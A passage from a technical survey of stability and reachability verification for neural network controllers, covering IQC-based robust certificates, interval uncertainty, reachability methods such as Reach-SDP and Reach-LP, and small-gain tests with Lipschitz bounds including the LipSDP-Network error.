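The containment LMIs are those of the nominal theorem, with zeros appended to each row Wᵢ because the filter does not feed the network. If both conditions hold, then for every Δ that satisfies the IQC, the equilibrium is stable and the ellipsoid xᵀP_x x ≤ 1 lies inside the region of attraction. Here P_x is the upper left block of P, which multiplies x. This ellipsoid is the slice of the larger ellipsoid defined by P at ψ = 0, the filter's initial state. The solver minimizes the trace of P_x and can also choose M if LMIs describe the admissible matrices.

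The proof differs from the nominal one because r(k)ᵀMr(k) can be negative at a single step, so V can rise. It therefore bounds the total change in V from step 0 to step N+1 instead of the change at each step. If the extended state has stayed in its ellipsoid up to step N, all the sector constraints have held and the IQC makes the sum of r(k)ᵀMr(k) over those steps non-negative, so V(ζ(N+1)) can't exceed V(ζ(0)). The next state is therefore in the ellipsoid too, and the induction continues.

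In the scalar example, the multipliers chosen above satisfy the robust theorem without any filter state, so they also certify the interval from −3 to 3 for every error with memory whose gain is at most 0.1. Such an error can exceed a tenth of the current command if earlier errors were small enough. V may then rise for a step, but it never exceeds its starting value.

Yin and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is at the origin, that Δ produces no output when it receives no input, and that Δ starts from rest. A miscalibrated steering motor that always adds half a degree violates the second assumption and moves the equilibrium. The third can fail when the network takes over from another controller while the actuator is still moving. The one-step delay q(k) = p(k−1) satisfied its IQC only because it started from rest. If it initially stores a value of 1 and p(0) is 0.5, the sum of p² − q²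 at step 0 is −0.75, which violates the IQC. The solver cannot detect these violations because its only information about Δ is the filter and M.

### A pendulum with its sine

In the pendulum experiment, Δ is a function that everyone knows. The equation of motion contains sin θ, and Yin and colleagues write it as θ minus the remainder

q = θ − sin θ

The linear part stays in A and the remainder becomes Δ. For angles within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright, the remainder lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and its slope is between 0 and 0.2548. A local sector constraint encodes the sector bound, and an off-by-one IQC encodes the slope bound. The off-by-one filter has one state, so P grows only from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3.

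The rest of the loop is a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, a motor that saturates at 0.7 N·m, and the 64-neuron tanh network from the earlier sections. During training, commands were drawn at random around the network's output, but the controller under analysis uses the output itself. The analysis represents the neurons and the saturation only by the local sector constraints described earlier.

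The bounds on θ − sin θ hold only locally, so the certificate must also keep the angle within 0.73. This requires one more containment condition, with the row (1, 0, 0) in place of Wᵢ. Yin and colleagues plot the resulting ellipse inside the limits on both the angle and the neuron inputs.

The bound on Δ follows from calculus, so it must hold for an ideal pendulum. But the certificate covers only the curvature of the sine. A wrong mass, a longer rod or a flexible joint would change the matrices A, B₁ and B₂, which are assumed to be known. The analysis also assumes that a model with steps of 0.02 seconds represents the continuous motion.

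### A car with an imperfect steering actuator

In the vehicle experiment, Δ represents actuator dynamics that really are unknown. The plant's four states are the car's distance from the lane edge, its angle to the road, and the rates of change of both. The car drives at 28 m/s, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. After the saturation, the actuator adds an error q = Δ(u), where Δ can be any stable linear system with gain at most 0.1 at every frequency.

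Yin and colleagues compared two certificates, both with a half-width of 0.6 for the first-layer inputs:

| | Sector constraints only | With off-by-one IQCs for the neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace of P_x | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(P_x⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible half-width | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume grows as the square root of the determinant, although they describe the two as proportional. The certified region is therefore about 1.85 times as large with the off-by-one IQCs, which in four dimensions makes a typical axis 17% longer. The comparison at 0.6 may not show either method at its best, since 0.6 is close to the limit of the first test and far from the limit of the second. However, the off-by-one filter requires a larger P, here with at least 2,346 unknowns instead of 10.

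A gain bound of 0.1 at every frequency is easy to violate. Suppose the steering motor does what the network commands, but one sample (0.02 seconds) late. The error is then q(k) = u(k−1) − u(k). If the command alternates between 1 and −1, the error has size 2, twenty times the bound. Even a command that oscillates once per second produces an error of about 13% of its amplitude. An IQC with a suitable filter can express a more realistic description that allows small errors for slow commands and large ones for fast commands.

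The certificate also applies only to a straight road. Training used road curvatures of up to 1/200 per metre, but Yin and colleagues set the curvature to zero for the analysis because a constant curve moves the equilibrium away from the origin.

### Parameters with tolerances

Manufacturers often specify a component by a nominal value and a tolerance. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu (2025) therefore assume that each entry of A and B lies in a known interval, and look for one P that works for every A and B within those intervals.

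The nominal decrease LMI contains AᵀPA, which is quadratic in A. Zhang and Xu use a Schur complement to rewrite it as a larger LMI in which A and B enter linearly. Any matrix in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and an average of negative definite matrices is negative definite, so checking the corners is enough. For the scalar plant with a growth factor between 1.15 and 1.25 and an input gain between 0.9 and 1.1, checking the four corners certifies intervals up to a half-width of about 2.49. The worst corner combines the highest growth factor with the lowest input gain. The same V decreases for every matrix in the box, so the certificate still holds if the parameters change from step to step within it.

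But each uncertain entry doubles the number of corners. To avoid counting them, Zhang and Xu bound the effect of each entry separately. If f is the deviation of an entry from its nominal value and |f| ≤ r, then for any γ > 0 and any numbers a and b,

2fab ≤ γr²a² + b²/γ

The right side no longer contains f, and the solver chooses γ. They derive three LMIs from this idea and prove that all three have solutions in exactly the same cases, so the choice between them affects only the computing time. They compared the fastest of the three with the corner test on chains of carts connected by springs and dampers, with a tolerance of 5% on every spring and damper:

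| Carts | States | Corner test: time | Volume | Fastest relaxed test: time | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 s | 0.531 | 0.098 s | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.153 s | 288.9 | 0.142 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 673.4 s | 2,051 | 0.169 s | 2,036 |
| 4 | 8 | unfinished after 3 hours | – | 0.320 s | 22,473 |

With three carts, the relaxed test is about 4,000 times faster and loses less than 1% of the volume. The networks are small, with two layers of 8 or 16 neurons each.

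The box can contain plants that don't exist. Zhang and Xu also certify the pendulum for lengths between 0.49 and 0.51 m. A longer rod reduces the effects of both gravity and the motor, but the box includes plants where gravity's effect is weak and the motor's is strong. The certificate remains valid when it covers these impossible plants, but is more conservative.

A plant model that assigns each parameter an interval is wrong if the true values lie outside those intervals or if the model has the wrong structure. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix cannot describe a third state, such as motor lag, whatever its entries. Parameter values can also be off by much more than the assumed tolerance. Zhang and Xu reuse the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues but list a friction coefficient of 0.05 N·m·s/rad, where Yin and colleagues list 0.5. One figure may be a misprint, but a 5% interval around either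 value would exclude the other.

### Commands held between irregular samples

When the sensor and controller share a communication network, the sensor may send the state only occasionally. The actuator holds the last command in between, so that command is based on an old state. In the scalar loop, holding each command for three steps multiplies a small state by −0.82 from one update to the next, so the loop still settles. Holding it for four steps gives a factor of −1.68, which makes the equilibrium unstable.

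*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* treats the difference e between the current state and the last transmitted one as the unknown quantity. Instead of assuming a bound on e, the method builds a trigger that enforces one. At regular checks, the trigger computes

β = ε₁‖x − xₑ‖² + ε₂‖x_sent − xₑ‖² − ‖e‖²

where the first two norms use one weight matrix and the third uses another. β is positive while the error is small compared with the distance from equilibrium. The trigger also keeps a running balance a, which shrinks by a fixed fraction μ at each check and then gains β. It sends a new state when a + gβ falls below zero, where g is a fixed positive number. If 1 − μ − 1/g is non-negative, the balance never becomes negative, so a large error at one check has to come out of savings from earlier ones, as in a hard IQC.

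The semidefinite program solves for the two weight matrices and P together, and it can include a further IQC for an uncertain plant. The proof adds to V a "looped" function of the state and time that has the same value at successive checks. The sum falls at every step, so V falls from one check to the next, though it may rise in between.

The trigger can enforce its bound only if each message arrives immediately and contains the true state. If the communication network loses a message, the actuator keeps the old command while the trigger measures e from a state that never arrived. The true error can then exceed the bound, and the certificate no longer applies. The analysis also requires the interval between checks to stay within the range given to the solver.

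### Distance from a trusted model

Engineers often have a linear design they already trust and want to know how far the network can depart from it. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, start the real loop and a linear reference loop from the same state and bound the difference between their outputs y and ŷ:

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

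Here d is the reference signal, x̂ is the state of the reference loop, and the norms are square roots of energies. A second theorem bounds the largest difference at any instant in terms of the same energies.

The two commands differ for two reasons. First, the network receives the true state instead of x̂. By the mean value theorem, this contributes a derivative of the network, evaluated at a point between the two states, times the state difference. Second, the network does not match the reference controller exactly even at the same state. Zenati and Aouf split this training error into a linear part, which they add to the known system, and a remainder, which they bound with an IQC.

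They apply the method to a robot arm with a 13-neuron network trained to make the arm behave like a linear system. The uncertain parts are θ − sin θ, for angles up to 90 degrees, and a remainder bounded by a sector of ±0.2. The computed γ is 0.04009, so the deviation would never exceed about 4% of the combined size of the reference signal and state.

The derivatives that Zenati and Aouf list for the trained network contradict this result. Near zero, they imply a command of about 11.21θ − 7r, where r is the desired angle. The arm's acceleration would then be 1.21θ − 2ω − 7r, where ω is the angular speed. With r = 0, a small angle would grow, while the reference loop returns to zero, so the derivatives and the 4% bound can't both be right. It is therefore safer to read the example as an illustration of the method than as a certified arm.

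Even if the example is computed correctly, other assumptions could fail. The sectors hold only for angles within 90 degrees, but the theorem has no condition that keeps the arm in that range. Zenati and Aouf infer the bound on the remainder from its small size relative to the signals near zero. That doesn't prove the bound for large signals, so it has to be checked over the whole operating range. The theorem's bound also assumes signals of finite energy. A set-point held forever has infinite energy, and the theorem then allows the accumulated error to grow without limit. Finally, a small deviation from the reference loop is reassuring only if that loop behaves well.

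### A plant known only from recorded data

Sometimes there is no model at all, only a network and a log of the plant's behaviour. Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, replace A and B with recorded states and commands. They collect the states before each step in a matrix X₋, the commands in U₋ and the states after each step in X₊. For a linear plant without noise,

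X₊ = A X₋ + B U₋

With n states and m commands, n + m steps of data are enough if the columns of X₋ stacked on U₋ are linearly independent. The change in V can then be written using only X₋ and X₊. The resulting LMI is the same size as the nominal one and has a solution exactly when the nominal one does, because such data determine A and B uniquely.

Data from the running loop may not meet the independence condition, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Close to equilibrium, the controller −0.7 tanh(x) is almost −0.7x, so state and command are almost proportional. If the logged state of the loop x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) halves at every step, we can infer only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. An unstable plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and a stable plant with a = 0.5 and b = 0, on which the controller has no effect, both fit the log. The remedy is to choose some commands to make the data informative, for example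 in a short experiment without the network.

With noise, many plants are consistent with the log, and the certificate has to cover all of them. Zhang and colleagues assume a bound on the total energy of the noise and derive a somewhat larger LMI that guarantees stability for every consistent plant. They test it on a linearized pendulum with the same 64-neuron controller and three recorded steps. The certified region has an area of 1.7601 without noise and 1.4165 with it, which is about 20% smaller. The theorem uses exactly n + m steps, so it can't use a longer log to narrow down the set of plants.

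The noise in this experiment is tiny. Its energy bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ limits the root of the summed squares to about 0.0007 in each state over all three steps. The noise must also act on the plant's motion, which excludes sensor noise, because that corrupts the state measurements both before and after each step.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the plant is linear. On a real pendulum 0.3 radians from upright, the difference between θ and sin θ changes the angular speed by about 0.0018 rad/s in one 0.02-second step. That is more than twice the noise allowed for all three steps together. An analyst who recorded the log at that angle and kept the same noise bound could certify a set of linear plants that doesn't describe the pendulum.

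## Bounding the states reached over a finite time

A certified region shows that a loop settles, but not how soon or by what route. A quadrotor that starts inside a certified ellipsoid may still hit a wall on its way to the resting point, or arrive too late. If the task is to reach a goal set within N steps and avoid forbidden sets until then, the analyst needs a bound on the reachable set at every step. Computing such a bound doesn't require an equilibrium, and the plant may change on a known schedule. For example, Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, allows the plant matrices and actuator limits to differ from step to step.

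### One step by hand

The loop from earlier, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), now starts from states between 1 and 2. The right side increases with x(k), so the ends of the interval map to the ends of the next one. The exact reachable set after one step is [0.667, 1.725].

This shortcut rarely works for larger loops, so a general method has to use bounds. The crudest approach bounds the two terms separately. Over the interval, 1.2x lies in [1.2, 2.4] and 0.7 tanh(x) in [0.533, 0.675], and subtracting the second range from the first gives [0.525, 1.867]. This is 27% wider than the exact set. Its lower end combines the plant term at x = 1 with the controller term at x = 2, which no single state produces. The calculation treats the terms as independent, although both depend on the same x and the controller term is largest when the state is largest.

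Inequalities that contain both the state and the activation output preserve this link. Write w = tanh(x). Between 1 and 2 the graph of tanh lies above its chord, so w ≥ 0.559 + 0.202x, and the interval itself gives (x − 1)(2 − x) ≥ 0. To prove that the next state never exceeds 1.725, add both inequalities with suitable weights:

(1.2x − 0.7w − 1.725) + 0.7(w − 0.559 − 0.202x) + 1.058(x − 1)(2 − x) = −1.058(x − 2)²

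up to rounding. The right side is never positive and the two added terms are never negative, so the first bracket can't be positive. The tangent at x = 1 gives the lower end, 0.667, in the same way, and the bounds are then exact.

### The semidefinite program

Reach-SDP finds such weights for a whole network. It collects the current state x, all the activation outputs w and the constant 1 in one vector

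z = (x, w, 1)

and writes everything it knows as quadratic forms in z.

The first step is to describe the starting set with quadratic inequalities. If the set is a polytope defined by Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ, every product (hᵢ − Hᵢx)(hⱼ − Hⱼx) is non-negative on it, and each product is weighted by a non-negative multiplier. An ellipsoid ‖Ex + e‖ ≤ 1 requires only one inequality, 1 − ‖Ex + e‖² ≥ 0. The weighted sum is zᵀM_in z.

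Hu and colleagues describe the network with the exact ReLU constraints and the slope constraints between pairs of neurons. The vector w also includes the two ReLU neurons that represent each command's limits. Each constraint involves only a few signals, and a matrix built from the weights and biases extracts them from z. The sum of these constraints is zᵀM_net z.

The third form describes the set that should contain the next state x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, which is also a linear function of z. For one side of a polytope, zᵀM_out z is a positive multiple of aᵀx⁺ − b. For an ellipsoid it is ‖Fx⁺ + f‖² − 1. The LMI is

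M_in + M_net + M_out ≤ 0

where "≤ 0" means negative semidefinite. Multiply it from both sides by the z of any state in the starting set. The first two terms are non-negative, so the third can't be positive, and the next state lies in the candidate set.

The remaining step is to make that set small. For a polytope, the analyst chooses the directions a in advance and the solver minimizes b for each one, which takes one SDP per side. For an ellipsoid, the solver minimizes −log det F, and a Schur complement turns the condition into an LMI in F and f. Hu and colleagues note that well-chosen directions can make a polytope very tight but are hard to find in high dimensions, where they recommend ellipsoids.

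### Why the error accumulates

To cover N steps, Reach-SDP uses each computed set as the starting set for the next SDP. Any state that one step adds unnecessarily then produces further unnecessary states at the next. The scalar loop shows how fast this can happen when the terms are bounded separately:

| Step | Exact reachable set | Terms bounded separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0.67, 1.73] | [0.53, 1.87] |
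| 2 | [0.39, 1.41] | [−0.04, 1.90] |
| 3 | [0.21, 1.07] | [−0.71, 2.31] |
| 4 | [0.11, 0.74] | [−1.54, 3.20] |
| 5 | [0.05, 0.44] | [−2.55, 4.48] |

After five steps the true states are all close to zero, but the computed set extends past 3.49, where the loop diverges.

The chord and tangent would keep the scalar bounds exact at every step, because the true reachable set of this loop is always an interval. With several state variables, even the best SDP adds some error. The true set is rarely an ellipsoid or a polytope with the chosen directions, so the enclosing shape includes states that no trajectory reaches. This is the wrapping effect again, now between time steps instead of layers. A larger set also loosens any local bounds on the neurons.

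One remedy is to analyse several steps together. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls the step-by-step method concrete and the joint method symbolic, and names scalability as the main difficulty of the symbolic method. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also notes that a longer joint horizon tightens the bounds but takes more computation. In Reach-SDP, the matrix for one step of a quadrotor with six states, three commands and 64 neurons is 77 × 77. A joint LMI for ten steps would need a separate copy of the neurons for each step, making the matrix 707 × 707. As a compromise, *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) analyses a few steps at a time and encloses the result in a box before continuing.

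### The double integrator and the quadrotor

Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP on two networks that imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. The smaller plant is a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes with a force of at most 1. Its network has two layers, of 10 and 5 neurons. The controller had to bring every state with position between 2.5 and 3 and velocity within 0.25 of zero into a box of half-width 0.25 around the origin in six steps, without exceeding a speed of 1. Hu and colleagues verified that it does, using eight-sided polytopes, which required 48 SDPs over the six steps. They plotted the computed sets, which lie close around the exact ones, but reported no measure of tightness and no run times.

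The quadrotor's network has two layers of 32 neurons. The starting set is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity, and the horizon is ten steps of 0.1 seconds. In the plots, the computed ellipsoids stay clear of a wall and end inside the goal box. The paper again gives no run times.

The quadrotor can't meet the full specification as printed, though. The specification limits each velocity to 1, but the position p_y starts near 4.7 and must be at most 3.5 one second later, which requires an average speed of at least 1.15. The plots show only a position limit, so the result is evidence that the quadrotor reaches the goal and avoids the wall, but not that it obeys the speed limits.

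### Linear bounds and a split starting set

Solving an SDP for every side of every set is slow. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, replace the SDP with a linear program. Their method, Reach-LP, encloses each activation between two straight lines, like the chord and tangent above, and combines the lines layer by layer into linear bounds on the command:

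Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α

To bound aᵀx⁺ from above, Reach-LP uses the upper line for each command that increases aᵀx⁺ and the lower line for each command that decreases it. This gives a linear function mᵀx + n that still relates the command to the state that caused it. Maximizing this function over a polytope is a linear program. Over a box with centre c and half-widths r, the maximum is mᵀc + |m|ᵀr + n, so no solver is needed.

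These bounds are looser than those of the SDP, but they take so little computation that Reach-LP can divide the starting set into cells, bound the trajectories from each cell separately and take the union. In the scalar loop, splitting [1, 2] at 1.5 tightens even the separate bounds from [0.525, 1.867] to [0.566, 1.766], which halves the excess width.

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator over five steps, with a network of two layers of 5 neurons and their own implementation of Reach-SDP:

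| Method | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and plant bounded separately, linear bounds | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Network and plant bounded separately, simulation-guided intervals | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 s | 34 |

With 16 cells, Reach-LP is about 160 times faster than Reach-SDP without splitting, and its error is six times smaller. Reach-SDP with 16 cells still gives the tightest bounds. The paper states that Reach-LP is 4,000 times faster than Reach-SDP when neither uses splitting, but the times in the table give a ratio of about 2,500.

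The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. An error of 207 means the set is about 14 times too wide in each direction. Such a loose set can still verify the task because the controller drives all the states towards the origin, so the true set is tiny and a set many times larger can fit inside the goal. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which Reach-SDP verified the task with an error of 206 but unsplit Reach-LP, with an error of 848, did not. The speed advantage was much smaller in that version, at 9.87 seconds for split Reach-LP against 20.31 for unsplit Reach-SDP, because Reach-LP still called a solver for every bound.

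The gap in running time widens as networks get deeper. For networks with ten layers of 5 neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75. Everett and colleagues also bounded the reachable states of a quadrotor with a 64-neuron network for 12 steps in 0.11 seconds, and those of a space station model with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds. Unlike the original Reach-SDP, Reach-LP also allows for bounded sensor noise and disturbances.

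Splitting works best for plants with few states, because halving the range of every state gives 4 cells for a double integrator but 64 for a quadrotor. A greedy variant saves some of this work by splitting only the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states.

### Constraints fitted to the activation

Better constraints can also improve the SDP. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit quadratic inequalities to the graph of tanh instead of deriving them from general properties such as its slope. They use an optimizer to search for a quadratic function of the input and output that is non-negative at sampled points on the graph and negative at chosen points off it.

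Samples alone cannot prove that a candidate is non-negative on the whole graph of tanh, so a second computation checks this. It encloses the graph in narrow bands around polynomials, with each band wide enough to include the approximation error, and uses sums of squares to prove that the candidate is non-negative on every band. The final family has nine constraints per neuron, valid for inputs between −20 and 20.

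Khalife and colleagues tested the fitted constraints on random tanh networks with inputs in [−1, 1], averaging over 100 networks of each size. The table compares them with two generic constraints per neuron (a sector and a bound on the output) and with α-CROWN, a tool that optimizes linear bounds of the kind Reach-LP uses. The percentages show how much wider or narrower the other methods' output intervals are than those from the fitted constraints.

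| Network | Generic constraints | α-CROWN | Time, fitted | Time, generic | Time, α-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 inputs, 6 layers of 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | 3.66 s | 0.65 s | 23.16 s |
| 10 inputs, 6 layers of 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | 300.8 s | 14.6 s | 22.6 s |
| 40 inputs, 2 layers of 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | 1.65 s | 0.43 s | 3.80 s |
| 40 inputs, 6 layers of 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | 378.0 s | 17.6 s | 21.7 s |

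The fitted constraints give the tightest intervals for wide networks but take a long time to compute, while α-CROWN does better on narrow, deep networks. α-CROWN ran on different hardware with a graphics processor, so its times are only roughly comparable.

None of these networks controlled a plant. In a closed loop, the fitted constraints could replace those in M_net, but a computation of this size would have to be repeated at every time step. Results for random weights may also be a poor guide to trained controllers. The paper's only feedback example is a car suspension with no neural network, whose actuator saturates at 100 N. Fitted constraints for the saturation gave an invariant ellipsoid (one that no trajectory leaves) that lies inside the ellipsoid obtained from a sector bound.

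### Working backwards from a target

Sometimes the analyst knows the target and wants the starting states that lead to it. Running the network in reverse won't find them, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any input that is zero or negative, and the weight matrices may have no inverse.

Everett and colleagues avoid this problem by first ignoring the network and computing a box around all states from which some permitted command leads to the target. They then bound the network's output over that box and keep the states from which every command within those bounds leads to the target.

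For the scalar loop, let the target be [−0.5, 0.5] and let the command range from −0.7 to 0.7. For each state in [−1, 1], some permitted command brings the next state into the target. The method splits this interval at zero. On [0, 1], tanh(x) lies between 0.762x and x, so the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.667x and is guaranteed to be in the target if x is at most 0.75. By symmetry, the method certifies [−0.75, 0.75], while the exact set of states that the controller brings into the target in one step is [−0.806, 0.806].

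An inner bound like this one is correct for a goal because every state in it reaches the target. A forbidden set requires an outer bound on the states that lead to it, so that every state outside the bound is safe. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes outer bounds and notes that they also accumulate error when each step starts from the previous bound.

### From a finite horizon to convergence

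Detailleur and colleagues list Reach-SDP among the existing methods for analysing stability, but its sets bound the state only up to step N. If the scalar loop starts at 3.6, its state is 3.76 after five steps, so a bound of 4 over that horizon is correct. But the state passes 7 by step 20 and keeps growing. Reaching a goal set does not prove stability either, because the trajectory may leave it again.

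If the computed set at step N lies inside a certified region of attraction, every trajectory from the starting set converges. Suppose the analyst has certified only [−2, 2] for the scalar loop. From starting states between 2.5 and 3, the exact reachable set after seven steps is [0.53, 1.80], which lies inside the certified region, so all of these states converge.

This works only if the reachability bounds are tight enough. When the two terms are bounded separately, the upper end of the computed interval falls to 2.39 at step six and then rises. It never drops below 2, so the proof fails even though every trajectory converges.

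Reach-SDP can make the last check directly. A quadratic inequality, (x − xₑ)ᵀP(x − xₑ) ≤ 1, defines the certified ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid can serve as the candidate set in M_out. A single feasibility test then checks whether every state in the set at step N−1 moves into the ellipsoid, which avoids the error from enclosing the final set in another shape.

Both computations must describe the same loop, with the same actuator limits, and the plant must not change after step N in a way the certificate doesn't cover. For unknown plant dynamics with memory, the robust certificates of the previous section assume that the unknown part starts from rest, which may be true at step 0 but generally isn't at step N. An actuator error bounded at every instant, such as the 10% error in the scalar example, doesn't cause this problem, because the bound holds from any step onwards.

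## Certificates that need only a Lipschitz bound on the controller

Most of the certificates so far require the network's weights and at least one multiplier per neuron. Computing them is hard for a very large network, or for one that engineers retrain every night. The small-gain theorem requires only the network's Lipschitz constant L. If L is 0.7, two states that differ by 1 lead to commands that differ by at most 0.7. The test is quick, but it fails to certify many stable loops.

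### The small-gain theorem

Take a stable linear plant whose L2 gain from command to state is γ, and a controller with π(0) = 0. The plant receives π(x) + d, where d is a disturbance. Write ‖x‖_N for the square root of the sum of ‖x(k)‖² from step 0 to step N. The plant's response is the sum of what the starting state causes and what the input causes, so for some constant β

‖x‖_N ≤ β‖x(0)‖ + γ‖π(x) + d‖_N

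The Lipschitz bound gives ‖π(x)‖_N ≤ L‖x‖_N. Substituting this and collecting terms leads to

(1 − γL)‖x‖_N ≤ β‖x(0)‖ + γ‖d‖_N

If γL < 1, dividing by 1 − γL bounds the energy of the state for every N. The L2 gain from d to x is then at most γ/(1 − γL). If there is no disturbance, the sum of ‖x(k)‖² over all k is finite, so the state converges to zero from every starting point.

Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, apply this theorem to neural network controllers and call the resulting condition "highly conservative".

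### The missing sign

A one-state plant shows where the conservatism comes from. For x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k), the identity

5(0.8x + u)² − 5x² = 25u² − x² − 0.8(x − 5u)²

holds for all x and u. Summed over time from rest, the left side equals 5x(N+1)², which is never negative, so the sum of x² is at most 25 times the sum of u². The gain is therefore at most 5. A long constant input pushes the state to almost five times its own value, so the gain is exactly 5, and only controllers with L < 0.2 pass the test.

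The controller −0.7 tanh(x) has L = 0.7, so the product is 3.5, far above 1, but the loop is still stable. For any x, tanh(x) equals sx for some s between 0 and 1, so the next state is (0.8 − 0.7s)x. Its magnitude is at most 0.8|x|, so the state converges to zero from any initial value.

The Lipschitz constant L does not depend on whether the controller pushes the state towards zero or away from it. The controller +0.7 tanh(x) has the same L as −0.7 tanh(x), but it makes the state leave zero and settle at 3.49 or −3.49. If the sign is unknown, 0.2 is the exact limit on L, because u = 0.2x gives x(k+1) = x(k), so the state never moves. If the controller is known to oppose the state, u = −sx keeps the loop stable for every s from 0 up to 1.8. For plants with several states, the test can be conservative even when the sign is unknown, because the proof also covers every controller with memory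 whose gain is at most L.

Subtracting a linear part from the controller recovers the sign of its slope. If u = −0.8x + r(x), the loop becomes x(k+1) = r(x(k)). The plant in this loop has gain 1, so r needs a Lipschitz constant below 1. For the controller −0.7 tanh(x), the remainder is r(x) = 0.8x − 0.7 tanh(x), whose slope lies between 0.1 and 0.8, so the test now succeeds. This method requires a bound on the difference between the network and the linear law, which L alone does not provide. Bounds on the controller's individual partial derivatives also preserve the sign.

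The same step makes the theorem usable for unstable plants, whose gain is infinite. Takase and colleagues give the linearized inverted pendulum as an example where the plain test does not apply. If the network is added to a linear controller that already stabilizes the plant, the test applies to the network alone. For example, the linear part −0.7x turns the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) into x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) plus the network's output. The stabilized plant has a gain of 2, so the loop stays stable with any added network with L < 0.5, as long as the actuator does not saturate.

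### Computing a bound on L

A weight matrix multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Activations such as tanh and ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never increase a distance. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L, and computing it takes one singular value per layer. The bound grows quickly with depth. A network with two hidden layers has three weight matrices, and if each has norm 2, the bound is 8.

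The product assumes that each layer receives the input that it stretches most, which may never happen. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this loss with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. It compares two inputs to the network and applies the slope bound to every neuron. With Δv and Δw as the changes in a neuron's input and output, the solver looks for the smallest L and multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

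2 Σᵢ tᵢ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) + ‖Δu‖² − L²‖Δx‖² ≤ 0

for all values of the changes. The sum is never negative for the real network, so ‖Δu‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖.

A network with two neurons, f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, is small enough to solve by hand. Let a and b be the changes in the two tanh outputs when the input changes by Δx. With both multipliers equal to 1,

2a(Δx − a) + 2b(Δx − b) + (a − b)² − Δx² = −(a + b − Δx)²

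The right side is never positive, so L = 1 is a valid bound. The product of the norms is √2 × √2 = 2, and the steepest slope of f is about 0.93.

### The error in LipSDP and its correction

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. The third was meant to be the most accurate, but it is wrong. Its constraint for a pair is

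(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0

This holds for the values of two neurons with the same activation, but it can fail for changes that start from different inputs. Biases cause the same problem in stability tests that couple neurons, but here no common resting point exists to restore the constraint.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved the constraint in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with a counterexample of two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. The left side of the constraint is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The paper uses a matrix form that doubles this value, and it reports −2 instead of the correct −3. Both numbers are negative, so the counterexample still holds.

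They also show how badly the bound can fail, using the two-neuron tanh network above, which approximates a cosine. Both neurons receive the same change of input, so the pair constraint reduces to −(a − b)² ≥ 0, which forces a = b. The program then accepts any L above zero, which would mean that the output never changes. But f falls from 1.02 at x = 0 to −0.03 at x = π/2. With such a bound, this controller would pass a small-gain test for every stable plant.

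Dropping the pair multipliers corrects the error and leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. The bounds Fazlyab and colleagues report for LipSDP-Network are therefore not evidence of accuracy. Analysts using an old implementation should check which variant it runs.

The two valid variants are fast enough for networks well beyond the size of typical controllers:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
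| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

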